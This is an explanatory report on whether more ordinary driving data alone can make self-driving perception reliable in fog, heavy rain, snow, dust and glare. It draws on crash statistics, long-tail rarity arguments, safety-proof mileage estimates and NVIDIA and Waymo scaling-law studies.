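# Can more driving miles alone fix self-driving perception in rare bad weather?

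## What does a self-driving car perceive, and what is the disagreement?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Developers train much of that software on recordings of driving, and it generally improves as they add more recordings. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells car owners a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives while the owner watches the road. Tesla has also started a taxi service.

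Engineers disagree about how self-driving cars will come to handle fog, heavy rain, snow, dust and glare. A fleet rarely meets the worst of this weather, so its recordings contain little of it, and the weather also degrades the signals that reach the sensors. More recorded driving might overcome both problems, or only the lack of recordings. The disagreement is mainly about perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor signals into an estimate of the road, the objects on it and their motion. The quality of that estimate limits planning, the choice of path and speed.

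### From signal to steering

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the curb at dusk onto a wet street that reflects headlights and shop signs. A car 30 meters away is approaching at 30 miles per hour and will cover that distance in a little over two seconds unless it brakes.

A camera records light from the scene, capturing the colors of traffic lights and the lettering on signs. Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that a camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it by comparing views from different angles or successive moments. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to each point they strike. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. Its outlines are coarser, but radio waves get through rain, fog and dust that block a camera's view. Unlike lidar and radar, which supply their own signal,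 a camera depends on available light, and a dark coat at dusk reflects very little of it.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older, modular design as a chain of separate programs. The car locates itself by matching its measurements to a stored map. The perception module then detects and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds. For the man in the dark coat, its output might be a box with a label and a few numbers: pedestrian, 30 meters ahead, walking left at 1.4 meters per second. The prediction module uses that motion to estimate that he will be in the car's lane in about two seconds. The planning module chooses a firm stop, and the control module applies the brakes. Every later step depends on the box. If it appears half a second late, the car has already covered nearly seven of the 30 meters, and if it never appears,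 the planning module has nothing to brake for.

The box also limits the information that reaches the planner. A smudge that might be a person or a reflection reaches the planner as a pedestrian or not at all, unless engineers have built a way to pass on the uncertainty. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, called such interfaces "leaky abstractions" because they lose the uncertainty in the raw measurements. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, also criticizes how perception modules are trained, because developers may tune them for detection scores that have only a weak connection to good planning.

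An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that developers train as a whole. Tesla's takes in video from eight cameras, along with the car's speed, the navigation route and sound. Elluswamy roughly estimates that 30 seconds of this input comes to two billion tokens (the small units a network's input is split into). The network has to turn these into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, 36 times a second. It doesn't have to draw a box around an object first, so the smudge at the curb can slow the car a little before anything inside the network represents a pedestrian.

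Developers commonly train such a network in two stages, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The network first learns to imitate human drivers from recordings. Developers then refine it, partly in simulated scenes, by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards safe and smooth driving. Imitation is weakest in rare situations, where there are few recordings and the human drivers reacted inconsistently.

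The two designs differ less than they may appear to. A large network trained end to end also controls Waymo's commercial cars, according to the company's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) and Understanding AI's later article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Miller says Waymo still keeps perception and planning distinct within that network, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Tesla's engineers attach probes to their network to read out the positions and shapes of nearby vehicles, so it too does something that can be called perception. The design affects how well a system uses faint evidence of a pedestrian, but neither design adds evidence that the sensors failed to collect.

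### Where the car drives, and who is watching

A developer can also decide that a car will not drive in certain weather. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, times of day and weather, in which a driving system is designed to work. The term comes from SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which gives the example of a system that works only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings.

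Weather complicates this boundary because it can change during a trip. In another of the standard's examples, a highway driving system that requires visible lane lines reaches a stretch where they are obscured. It can rely briefly on other means, such as a digital map or the car ahead, but if the lines stay hidden it prompts the human to take over. Waymo sets guidelines for when its cars will operate based on local conditions, as it explained in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). A fleet that stays parked in thick fog doesn't need to be able to perceive the road in it, but its operator needs to know when fog is coming.

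The human's role also varies across the six levels of driving automation that SAE International defines. In supervised operation (Levels 1 and 2), a driver monitors the system, corrects its mistakes and does the rest of the driving. At Level 3, the human may stop monitoring but must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to monitor or take over, and the system must reach a safe stop by itself when it cannot continue. In this report, "driverless" means Level 4 operation.

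The version of FSD that Tesla's customers use is supervised. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation summary from the American road-safety regulator, classes it as driver assistance. Waymo's public service is driverless and had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Tesla removed the human safety monitors from robotaxis in Austin at the start of 2026, according to Elluswamy. In November, both companies were bringing robotaxis to Detroit, where WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) described the coming snow and ice as potentially one of the industry's toughest tests.

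### What a mile counts for

Companies cite their mileage both as training data and as proof of safety. In training, a network learns from recordings of the miles driven, so their value depends on what the recordings contain, and a human may have done all the driving. To show safety, companies compare the distance driven with the number of crashes. The value of that evidence depends on who was in charge, on what roads and in what weather. A supervised mile through fog without a crash is evidence about the car and its driver together, since the driver may have braked.

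Tesla's running total of FSD miles counts distance driven under supervision with FSD engaged. It is easy to confuse with the amount of data used for training, which could be larger or smaller. In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) compared that figure with the running total. A few months later Carscoops reported that the total had passed 10.03 billion miles and was growing by about 29 million a day, while owners still had no unsupervised version. Elluswamy said that the whole fleet can produce 500 years of driving data every day, which at an average of 30 miles per hour would be about 130 million miles. He also said that most of it is boring and that Tesla collects only the interesting parts.

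Waymo reports more than 200 million miles driven without a human driver, and argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace such miles. It has far less experience in snow. In October 2025, when its driverless total stood above 100 million miles, Waymo put its driving in snowy conditions at tens of thousands of miles.

### The question, and three ways to fail

With these terms in place, the question can be put exactly:

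> If a developer keeps the same sensors and training method, and adds only more ordinary driving, will perception in fog, heavy rain, snow, dust and glare become good enough for driverless operation?

Ordinary driving means driving in whatever conditions the fleet encounters, with bad weather appearing as often as it naturally occurs. The sensors stay the same, so developers cannot add a radar. The training method also stays the same, so they cannot seek out foggy recordings, simulate snow or give the network a map it did not have before. The question covers whether the car can recognize ice, but not whether its tires can grip it.

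On a strict reading of the question, Tesla does not rely on more miles alone. Its engineers already filter the fleet's data for rare events, and Elluswamy describes a bet on larger networks and more computation as well as more data. A negative answer would therefore not refute Tesla's whole approach or show that every car needs lidar.

Much depends on why perception fails. Suppose that fog has settled on the same street and the car does not brake for the pedestrian.

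The network may have had too few examples. In that case, the camera's images show enough for an attentive human to find the person, but the network has learned from few foggy crossings and gives the gray shape too little weight. The remedy is more examples of foggy crossings, which ordinary driving supplies slowly and selected recordings or simulation may supply faster.

The camera signal may also lack the information needed to detect a pedestrian. Fog can scatter so much light that frames with and without a pedestrian differ by less than the camera's noise. Training cannot improve a network's estimates beyond the best its input allows, and for such a frame the best estimate is little more than a guess based on how often people cross there. The missing information has to come from somewhere else. Radar might provide it, or a lens-cleaning system if something on the lens is blocking the view.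 A map can supply the position of the curb, though not of a pedestrian. Driving more slowly also helps because it gives the car time to react to what it can detect only at close range.

Unnoticed degradation is a different kind of fault, in which the car's sensing has become poor but the system keeps driving at the speed it would choose on a clear evening. A car that cannot make out the next 30 meters may still be safe if it detects the problem and slows down, stops or hands over to a driver. This requires degradation detection, in which the system monitors its own sensing, and a rule for what to do when the monitor raises an alarm. More miles would help only if they trained the system to detect when its sensing is poor.

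One crash can involve more than one of these faults. NHTSA reviewed FSD crashes in glare and in airborne obscurants such as dust, and found that the system did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In several crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These findings establish unnoticed degradation, but they don't show whether the camera images held enough information for a better-trained network to find the vehicle. To find out, an engineer would have to retrain the network on many more such scenes and run it again on the same frames, or check the frames against a second sensor that did register the vehicle.

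### Who holds which view

Tesla's leaders think the main difficulty is learning to interpret what the cameras record. Elluswamy says the cameras already provide enough information and that extracting it is "an AI problem". Musk goes further and argues that lidar and radar make a car less safe because they can disagree with the cameras, as Electrek (2025) reported. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, thinks the main difficulty is what the sensors can detect. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," he told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

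Other developers combine the two approaches. Wayve, a British company, trains end to end but does not insist on cameras alone, and Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has designed a robotaxi that could drive using either its cameras alone or its lidar and radar alone, according to Miller. NHTSA describes the suspected defect in FSD as a failure to detect degraded sensing and warn the driver in time, not as the lack of a particular sensor.

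## How rare are dangerous weather conditions in driving data?

Wet and snowy roads are fairly common in driving data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used more than 8,000 hours of the chipmaker NVIDIA's recordings from over ten countries, with the mix of conditions kept close to that of real-world driving. Wet roads made up 25% of the data, night driving 9%, and snowy or icy roads 5%, or about 400 hours.

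These shares describe the road surface, but perception depends more on how clear the air and the lens are. Snow can cover a road for days after a storm while every pedestrian on it is in plain view. The wet 25% includes both streets drying after a shower and downpours that hide the car ahead, and the published breakdown has no entry for fog or dust. The fraction of these hours with weather that makes cameras fail is therefore unknown. The cases that matter most for safety, such as a person stepping into the road during that weather, make up a much smaller fraction.

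### Weather in the crash records

*How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), reports nearly 745,000 weather-related crashes a year in the United States from 2019 to 2023, based on the weather at the time of the crash. These made up 12% of all crashes and caused more than 3,800 deaths a year. An older edition, *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, gives 22% for 2005 to 2014, but the two percentages are not comparable because the older one also includes crashes on slick pavement under a clear sky.

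Rain accounts for most of the bad-weather total. NHTSA's count of fatal crashes in 2024 came to 36,297, including some in unknown weather that the table leaves out:

| Weather | Fatal crashes | Share of all fatal crashes | Portion in darkness without street lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31,630 | 87% | 27% |
| Rain | 2,455 | 6.8% | 31% |
| Snow or sleet | 365 | 1.0% | 32% |
| Other | 448 | 1.2% | 46% |

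Fog and dust have no row of their own and would fall under "other".

These numbers vary greatly by location. Texas, where Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin, had 151,432 rural crashes in 2024, according to the state transportation department's *Weather Conditions for Crashes 2024*. Only 268 (0.2%) happened in snow and 1,546 (1%) in fog. Of the fog crashes, 2.2% killed someone, compared with 1.2% in clear or cloudy weather and 0.8% in rain. The low figure for rain fits a finding by the AAA Foundation, a road-safety research group, that bad weather raises the risk of minor crashes more than that of severe ones.

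None of these figures is a share of miles driven, and bad weather's share of crashes overstates its share of driving because it makes crashes more likely. The North Carolina Institute for Climate Studies examined more than 125,000 fatal crashes and found them 34% more likely during precipitation, as the Augusta Free Press reported in *Even light rain increases the risk of traffic fatalities, study finds*. On that basis, the 8% of fatal crashes that happen in rain, snow or sleet would correspond to roughly 6% of driving. Probably 1% of driving or less happens in fog, and only part of that is in fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian 30 meters away.

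### Counting examples of one situation

Let p be the chance of meeting a particular situation on any given mile, and n the number of miles a fleet drives. The fleet can expect to meet that situation pn times. If the encounters are independent, the chance of never meeting it is e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Snow is falling on 0.5% of a fleet's miles, 10% of those miles are at night, and a pedestrian is in the road once per 10,000 miles. Multiplying the three gives the rate of pedestrians in the road on snowy nights:

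> 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00000005 per mile, or one case per 20 million miles

A fleet that drives 20 million miles will encounter one such case on average, but it has a 37% chance of encountering none. It would have to drive about 60 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one. Waymo's driverless total of about 200 million miles would yield about 10 cases, and the 10 billion miles that Musk named would yield 500. Tesla's 29 million supervised miles a day would yield one or two. The best argument for a very large fleet is that it would routinely encounter events that a small operator might never see.

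Five hundred cases may still be too few, because they have to cover children and adults, dark and light coats, wet and powdery snow, and lit and unlit streets. Engineers also have to hold some back to test the network. If they hold back 100 and the network finds the pedestrian in every one, they can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 3% of such cases.

### Where the multiplication fails

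This calculation holds only if the fleet drives in snow as often as snow falls. An operator that parks its cars when snow is forecast collects no examples, however many miles it drives on other days. If the cars skip 90% of snowy miles, the 500 cases fall to 50, and those will come mostly from light snow because heavy storms keep cars off the road. In a supervised fleet, drivers can also reduce the count by switching the system off in bad weather. Those miles are then left out of the running total, although the cameras may still record them.

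Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that they are independent. The correct factors are the share of miles with snow, the share of *snowy* miles at night, and the rate of pedestrians in the road on *snowy nights*. People stay home in a snowstorm, which lowers that last rate, but unplowed sidewalks push those who do go out into the road, which raises it. Weather and darkness are correlated in NHTSA's fatal crash data, where 27% of crashes in normal weather happened in unlit darkness, compared with 46% of those in "other" weather. Part of that gap may reflect higher risk rather than more driving, so we can't get the correct factors from the crash table. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) also warn that road testing over many miles is likely to miss important cases because some failures are "neither random nor independent".

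Snow cases also cluster in storms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each big storm produces 50 cases and a billion miles of driving includes one such storm on average. The average is still 50 cases per billion miles, but the chance of getting none rises from practically zero to 37%. Fifty cases from one storm in one city are also less useful than 50 separate examples, because the streets, the light and the type of snow repeat.

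### The long tail

A pedestrian on a snowy night is only one of very many kinds of situation in the long tail. Each kind is rare, but together they are not negligible, and nobody can list them in advance. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who specializes in self-driving car safety, showed why the number of kinds matters. He imagined a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and a developer that tests it for a billion miles, fixing each problem it finds.

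A car that meets a surprise once per million miles could improve greatly or hardly at all after a billion miles of testing, depending on how many kinds of surprise there are. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the car meets every kind about ten times and the developer can fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the car meets only 1% of them. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

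Real driving is a mixture of common and rare kinds. A standard way to describe such a mixture is to rank the kinds from most to least frequent and suppose that frequency falls in proportion to rank^(−s), where s is above 1. A larger s means that the frequencies drop off faster. After n miles, the fleet has probably met the kinds for which pn is at least 1. That cutoff lies at a rank proportional to n^(1/s), and the combined frequency of all kinds beyond any rank K is roughly proportional to K^(−(s−1)). Substituting the cutoff for K gives:

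> share of driving in kinds not yet met ≈ constant × n^(−(1 − 1/s))

| s | Reduction in that share from 100 times the miles | Miles needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10-fold | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 4.6-fold | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.25 | 2.5-fold | 100,000 times as many |

More miles always help in this model, but at s = 1.25 they help too slowly for any fleet to cover the tail of rare conditions by driving. A network may also need more than one example to learn a kind of condition. If it needs 100 examples of each kind, the cutoff moves from pn = 1 to pn = 100, which has the same effect as dividing the fleet's mileage by 100.

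A developer can get a good idea of where s lies from its own logs, but not from a mileage total. An estimate due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. The result approximates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. Koopman's car has about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would have turned up exactly once by then, so the estimate would be close to zero. If there were 100,000 kinds, about 990 would have turned up exactly once, and the estimate would be about 99%.

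Koopman's slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". His position paper, which he summarized in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), says only that such a distribution could defeat the approach of driving until something fails and then fixing it. He has since grown more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that companies have found so many rare cases that they cannot catch them all, and that retraining on a known case does not always fix it. He gives the example of a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

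The main reason to treat the table above as pessimistic is that a network surely does not, to some extent, have to learn each kind separately. One trained on pedestrians in rain and pedestrians at night may cope with a rainy night even if its training data included none, and then the number of kinds matters much less than the formula suggests. But weather also changes things that seem unrelated to it, such as clothing. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, although its training data presumably included plenty of pedestrians in other clothes. The apparent cause was that the data included no rain or construction zones, where people wear yellow.

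### A measured tail

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, for testing end-to-end driving systems on rare situations. In a case study of the paper's method, an automatic search of 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of what the search found, leaving 0.03% of the original miles, or roughly one mile in 3,000.

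The 0.03% covers everything that met the criteria, so any single kind of event is far rarer. The 11 categories include construction zones, cyclists, debris and emergency vehicles, and only a few criteria involve weather, such as flooded roads and crossing pedestrians whom weather makes hard to see. The figure therefore doesn't measure how rare dangerous weather is, since it includes events like a scooter falling over in sunshine and can leave out a drive through thick fog on an empty freeway. The search also relied heavily on labels that Waymo's software generated, including object detections. If that software missed a pedestrian in fog, the search would have had no label to find, so it may undercount the cases where perception did worst.

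Systems that score well on these clips can still handle many of them badly. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, compared the paths that leading research planners chose in 151 scenes from the dataset with the path an expert had driven. Reviewers found that one planner introduced a new danger in 65% of scenes and another did so in 51%. The reviewers were told to flag any plausible threat, so these are not crash rates, and the test concerned planning more than perception. The results fit the paper's claim that as average driving improves, the remaining risk concentrates in the rarest cases.

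### Why a network learns slowly from rare examples

Koopman's argument depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the shape of the tail doesn't matter, because the way networks learn makes rarity a problem even for a single, well-understood kind of event.

In each training step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each would adjust the network's parameters, and applies the average adjustment, called the gradient. If one frame in a million shows a pedestrian in fog, almost every batch contains none. When a batch does include one, the other frames outweigh it in the average.

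Liu and Feng's theorem compares two estimates of the ideal adjustment. One averages the contributions of all examples, and the other sets the contributions of ordinary examples to zero, keeping only the safety-critical ones. If ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, both estimates are right on average, but the one from all examples has at least 1/ρ times the variance, where ρ is the share of examples that are safety-critical. If one example in a million is critical, that factor is a million. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. Halving the share of critical examples doubles the factor.

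A factor of a million is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The theorem assumes that a network learns nothing about critical examples from ordinary ones. That suits Liu and Feng's application, training simulated cars to provoke dangerous situations, but it suits perception less well, because a network learns something about the shape of a pedestrian in fog from seeing pedestrians in sunshine. The theorem also assumes that ordinary and critical examples produce adjustments of similar size, which Liu and Feng say holds best early in training. Later, the network handles ordinary frames well, so those frames should produce smaller adjustments and less noise.

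Liu and Feng say that existing methods for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to 1. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. In an earlier version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they explain that the network needs near misses as well as crashes to learn what distinguishes a successful escape from a collision.

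Their first remedy is to train on more rare events, whether collected on the road or generated by other means. They also hope for networks that generalize better, pointing out that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. That comparison is encouraging, although a learner driver already has many years of experience seeing in rain and fog.

### Learning a case and proving safety

The best-known mileage figures in this field are for proving that a car is safe, not for training it. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The chance of driving n miles without a death is the same e^(−pn), but p is now the rate of failures. For a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that chance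 falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which gives 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers.

Real fleets will have some deaths, which increases the number of miles required. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to show that a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Less serious events happen more often, so measuring their rates takes far less driving. For police-reported crashes, the equivalent figure is 65 million miles, and 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show a rate no worse than the human one.

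In 2016 such distances looked out of reach, since a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. Driverless cars have since covered enough miles to compare ordinary crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. According to TechSpot, the comparison covered roughly 50 million miles, and Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles while human drivers had 4.06. Deaths are still harder to compare. At the 2024 rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), a fleet would need about 250 million driverless miles without a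 death to show that its rate is no higher.

How well a network learns to handle a situation depends on how many examples of it the network gets. Proving that a fleet is safe requires miles driven with much the same software, and the resulting safety record combines failures of every kind. A fleet can therefore have a good record and still be bad in fog. Suppose thick fog covers 0.1% of its miles and its cars crash ten times as often there as elsewhere. The fog would raise the overall crash rate by less than 1%, which is too little to notice.

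Proving that a self-driving car is safe in bad weather requires driving it in that weather. If snow falls on 0.5% of a fleet's miles, as in the invented example, the fleet would have to drive 50 billion miles to collect 250 million in snow. Kalra and Paddock's standard for reported crashes is lower, at 1.6 million miles without a crash, but in October 2025 Waymo put its snow driving at tens of thousands of miles. People crash more often in snow, which makes the human rate easier to match, but even if they crashed ten times as often, the requirement would still be 160,000 miles.

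## How much does driving improve as training data grow?

Engineers measure this by training the same kind of network on increasing amounts of driving, testing each version on the same recordings and plotting the errors. Several groups have published such curves since 2024, using up to 447,000 hours of driving. More data reduced the error on recordings in all of them, but the gains shrank as the datasets grew. Most of the studies measured planning or driving as a whole, not perception.

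### The case for scale

The argument for more data comes largely from language models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers add text, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The curve held over seven orders of magnitude, so a developer can fit it to small models and predict how well a large one will do. Waymo has since found similar curves for the software that predicts and plans motion. *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, its public summary of that research, concludes that developers can "begin to know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance.

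If the same is true of perception in bad weather, engineers would not have to solve fog as a separate problem or guess in advance which conditions matter. A larger fleet would record more driving in fog. More data also makes it worthwhile to train a larger network, which may pick up fainter traces of a pedestrian, and much of what the network learns in sunshine about the shapes and movements of people should carry over to bad weather.

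A car can also learn from the drivers around it. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the research behind Waymo's summary, estimated that ten miles of observing other road users improve a planner as much as two or three miles of a human driving the car itself. All the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so recordings from other vehicles may be less useful.

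In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, dated July 20, 2016, Elon Musk wrote that "worldwide regulatory approval will require something on the order of 6 billion miles". Tesla's cars were then adding just over 3 million miles a day, and at that rate 6 billion would take about five and a half years. Musk also promised a car ten times safer than manual driving through "massive fleet learning", but he gave the 6 billion figure for regulatory approval, not for that safety goal.

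Musk gave his figure of roughly 10 billion miles for training about a week into January 2026. He explained why in the same post, which CleanTechnica quotes: "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." He was replying to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, who had written about the gap between demonstrations and finished products, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) treats the new number as an increase from 6 billion. Musk may well have become less optimistic, but his original wording doesn't show it, because the 6 billion miles were for regulatory approval and the 10 billion were for training.

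Tesla had about 7 billion FSD miles when Musk wrote the post and passed 10 billion in May, after daily mileage doubled in four months, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). About 3.7 billion of those miles were in cities, according to Carscoops. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that customers' cars would not get unsupervised FSD until the second quarter of 2027. In December, Musk was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth the following year, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*.

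The running total doesn't measure training data, so this evidence doesn't refute the January estimate. But it raises the question of where a number like 10 billion could come from.

### Power laws and error floors

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives error as a function of data, model size or computation. For data, it usually looks like this:

> error = floor + a × (amount of data)^(−b)

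The fit determines the floor and the positive numbers a and b. If the floor is zero, every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. With b = 0.4, for example, a doubling cuts it by 24% and a tenfold increase by 60%. If the floor is above zero, those percentages apply only to the part of the error above it.

The curve is smooth, so it shows no mileage at which a car suddenly becomes safe. To calculate a required mileage from it, a developer has to choose an acceptable error and know a, b and the floor for the kind of error that matters. Musk gave none of these values in his post. If the acceptable error is below the floor, no amount of additional mileage will achieve it.

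Several things can create a floor. Two good drivers will take the same corner at slightly different speeds, so nobody can predict a human's path exactly. The sensors may miss information the task requires. The network may be too small, or its training labels may contain mistakes. More miles with the same sensors, network and labeling method remove none of these limits, but only the unpredictability of the world applies to every possible system. Nobody can measure a floor directly, because that would require unlimited training data, so the fitting program estimates it from how the curve bends.

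### From camera images to a path

The clearest numbers for camera-based driving come from NVIDIA. Naumann and colleagues trained a deliberately simple end-to-end network on ten datasets, each twice the size of the one before, from 16 hours to 8,192. The network received one frame from a forward camera, the car's current motion and an instruction such as an upcoming turn, and predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. The researchers measured how far the end of that path was from where the human driver had gone. This is an open-loop test, which compares predictions with a recording. The test drives came from places absent from the training data.

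With the error scaled so that the 16-hour network scores 1, the best fit was:

> normalized final error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours, the second term has shrunk to 0.038 out of a total of 0.581. More data can reduce only that term, so under this fit unlimited data would cut the error by just 6.6%, from the measured 0.91 meters to a floor of about 0.85. The table shows the fit converted to meters and is based on an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour, close to the average in NVIDIA's data.

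| Training data | Approximate distance | Final error under the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 500 miles | 1.56 m |
| 256 hours | 8,000 miles | 1.09 m |
| 8,192 hours | 250,000 miles | 0.91 m |
| 281,000 hours | 8.4 million miles | 0.87 m |
| 333 million hours | 10 billion miles | 0.85 m |

The last two rows extend the fit far beyond its data. Naumann and colleagues themselves calculated that, starting from 8,192 hours, a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. For a small developer, 273,000 hours is a huge amount of driving, but Tesla's customers together cover the same distance in about seven hours with FSD engaged. A fleet that large could exhaust the gains this curve offers within hours, and more driving would not take it below the floor.

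The estimated error floor depends on how many datasets are included in the fit. When the researchers fitted the same formula to only the five smallest datasets, up to 256 hours, they got a floor of zero, which implies that the error would keep falling toward zero as data grew. Adding a sixth dataset moved the floor to 0.79 meters, eight datasets put it at 0.81, and the fit to all ten corresponds to 0.85. Early fits also underestimated how much data was needed. One that used data up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. For turns, the prediction was 2,789 hours. A 5% gain may therefore require more than the estimated 273,000 hours.

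A larger network needed much less data, however. The researchers replaced the part that processes images, which had 11 million parameters, with one that had 24 million. The new network matched the old 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours of data, and with just 1,815 for lane changes. The 0.85 meters is therefore an estimate of the best that one small network could do with a single low-resolution frame and no memory of the previous moment, not a limit on what any camera system could do. With 512 hours of data, adding two side cameras also reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4–5%, though it made almost no difference to driving within a lane.

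Larger networks have shown the same flattening. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), another NVIDIA project, trained a network with 500 million parameters on up to 2 million video segments. The error fell from 0.880 meters with 500,000 segments to 0.874 with all 2 million, a 0.7% improvement for four times the data. But every version trained for the same number of steps, so training repeated each segment fewer times when the dataset was larger. Longer training might have produced a bigger gain.

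All these errors were measured on recordings. Naumann and colleagues also ran their networks in a closed-loop test, where the system's actions change what happens next. They put the networks on two simulated highways with little traffic and measured the average distance before the car left the road. The distance grew with the training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometer even with 32 times as much data, although the predictions kept improving.

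### From lists of objects to a path

Waymo's study supports the case for scale much more strongly. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of human driving, about 55 times NVIDIA's total. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model used five seconds of history to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once.

These models received the output of Waymo's perception system rather than images. That output gave the position, speed, heading and size of each road user, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights. If the perception system had missed the man in the dark coat, he would not have been in the input, and no amount of extra driving data could have taught the model to detect him. The study therefore measures how much planning improves with more data when a separate system has already handled perception.

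Waymo's scaling law relates error to computation. As the researchers enlarged the model and the dataset together, error fell as a power law. With ten times the computation, the best results came from a model about four times as large and a little under three times as much data. For a given amount of computation, the best models were about 50 times smaller than language models, which left more computation for training on examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because so much of the data shows driving straight ahead that a model needs many examples to encounter less common maneuvers. Of the findings in these studies, this one best supports having a large fleet.

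The Waymo curve also bends toward a floor. The paper's leading explanations are the limited size of the dataset, the overlap between examples cut from the same clip, and the basic set of features that the perception system passes on. More driving could remove the first cause, but it would not restore the information missing from those features. The models also predicted the path of Waymo's own car more easily than the paths of other vehicles, which the researchers attribute partly to the fact that data on its own motion has no perception noise. If perception noise raises the floor, the floor should be higher in fog, where perception gets worse, but the study has no separate results for fog.

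Waymo's closed-loop test gave the opposite result to NVIDIA's. The researchers gave each model a route and let it drive through 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as computation increased, again leveling off toward a constant. Since two of the three conditions concern progress, the score partly measures how closely the car imitates a human, and a car that cautiously crawls through fog could fail. The researchers also warn that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a law for closed-loop driving, though Waymo's public summary sounds more certain.

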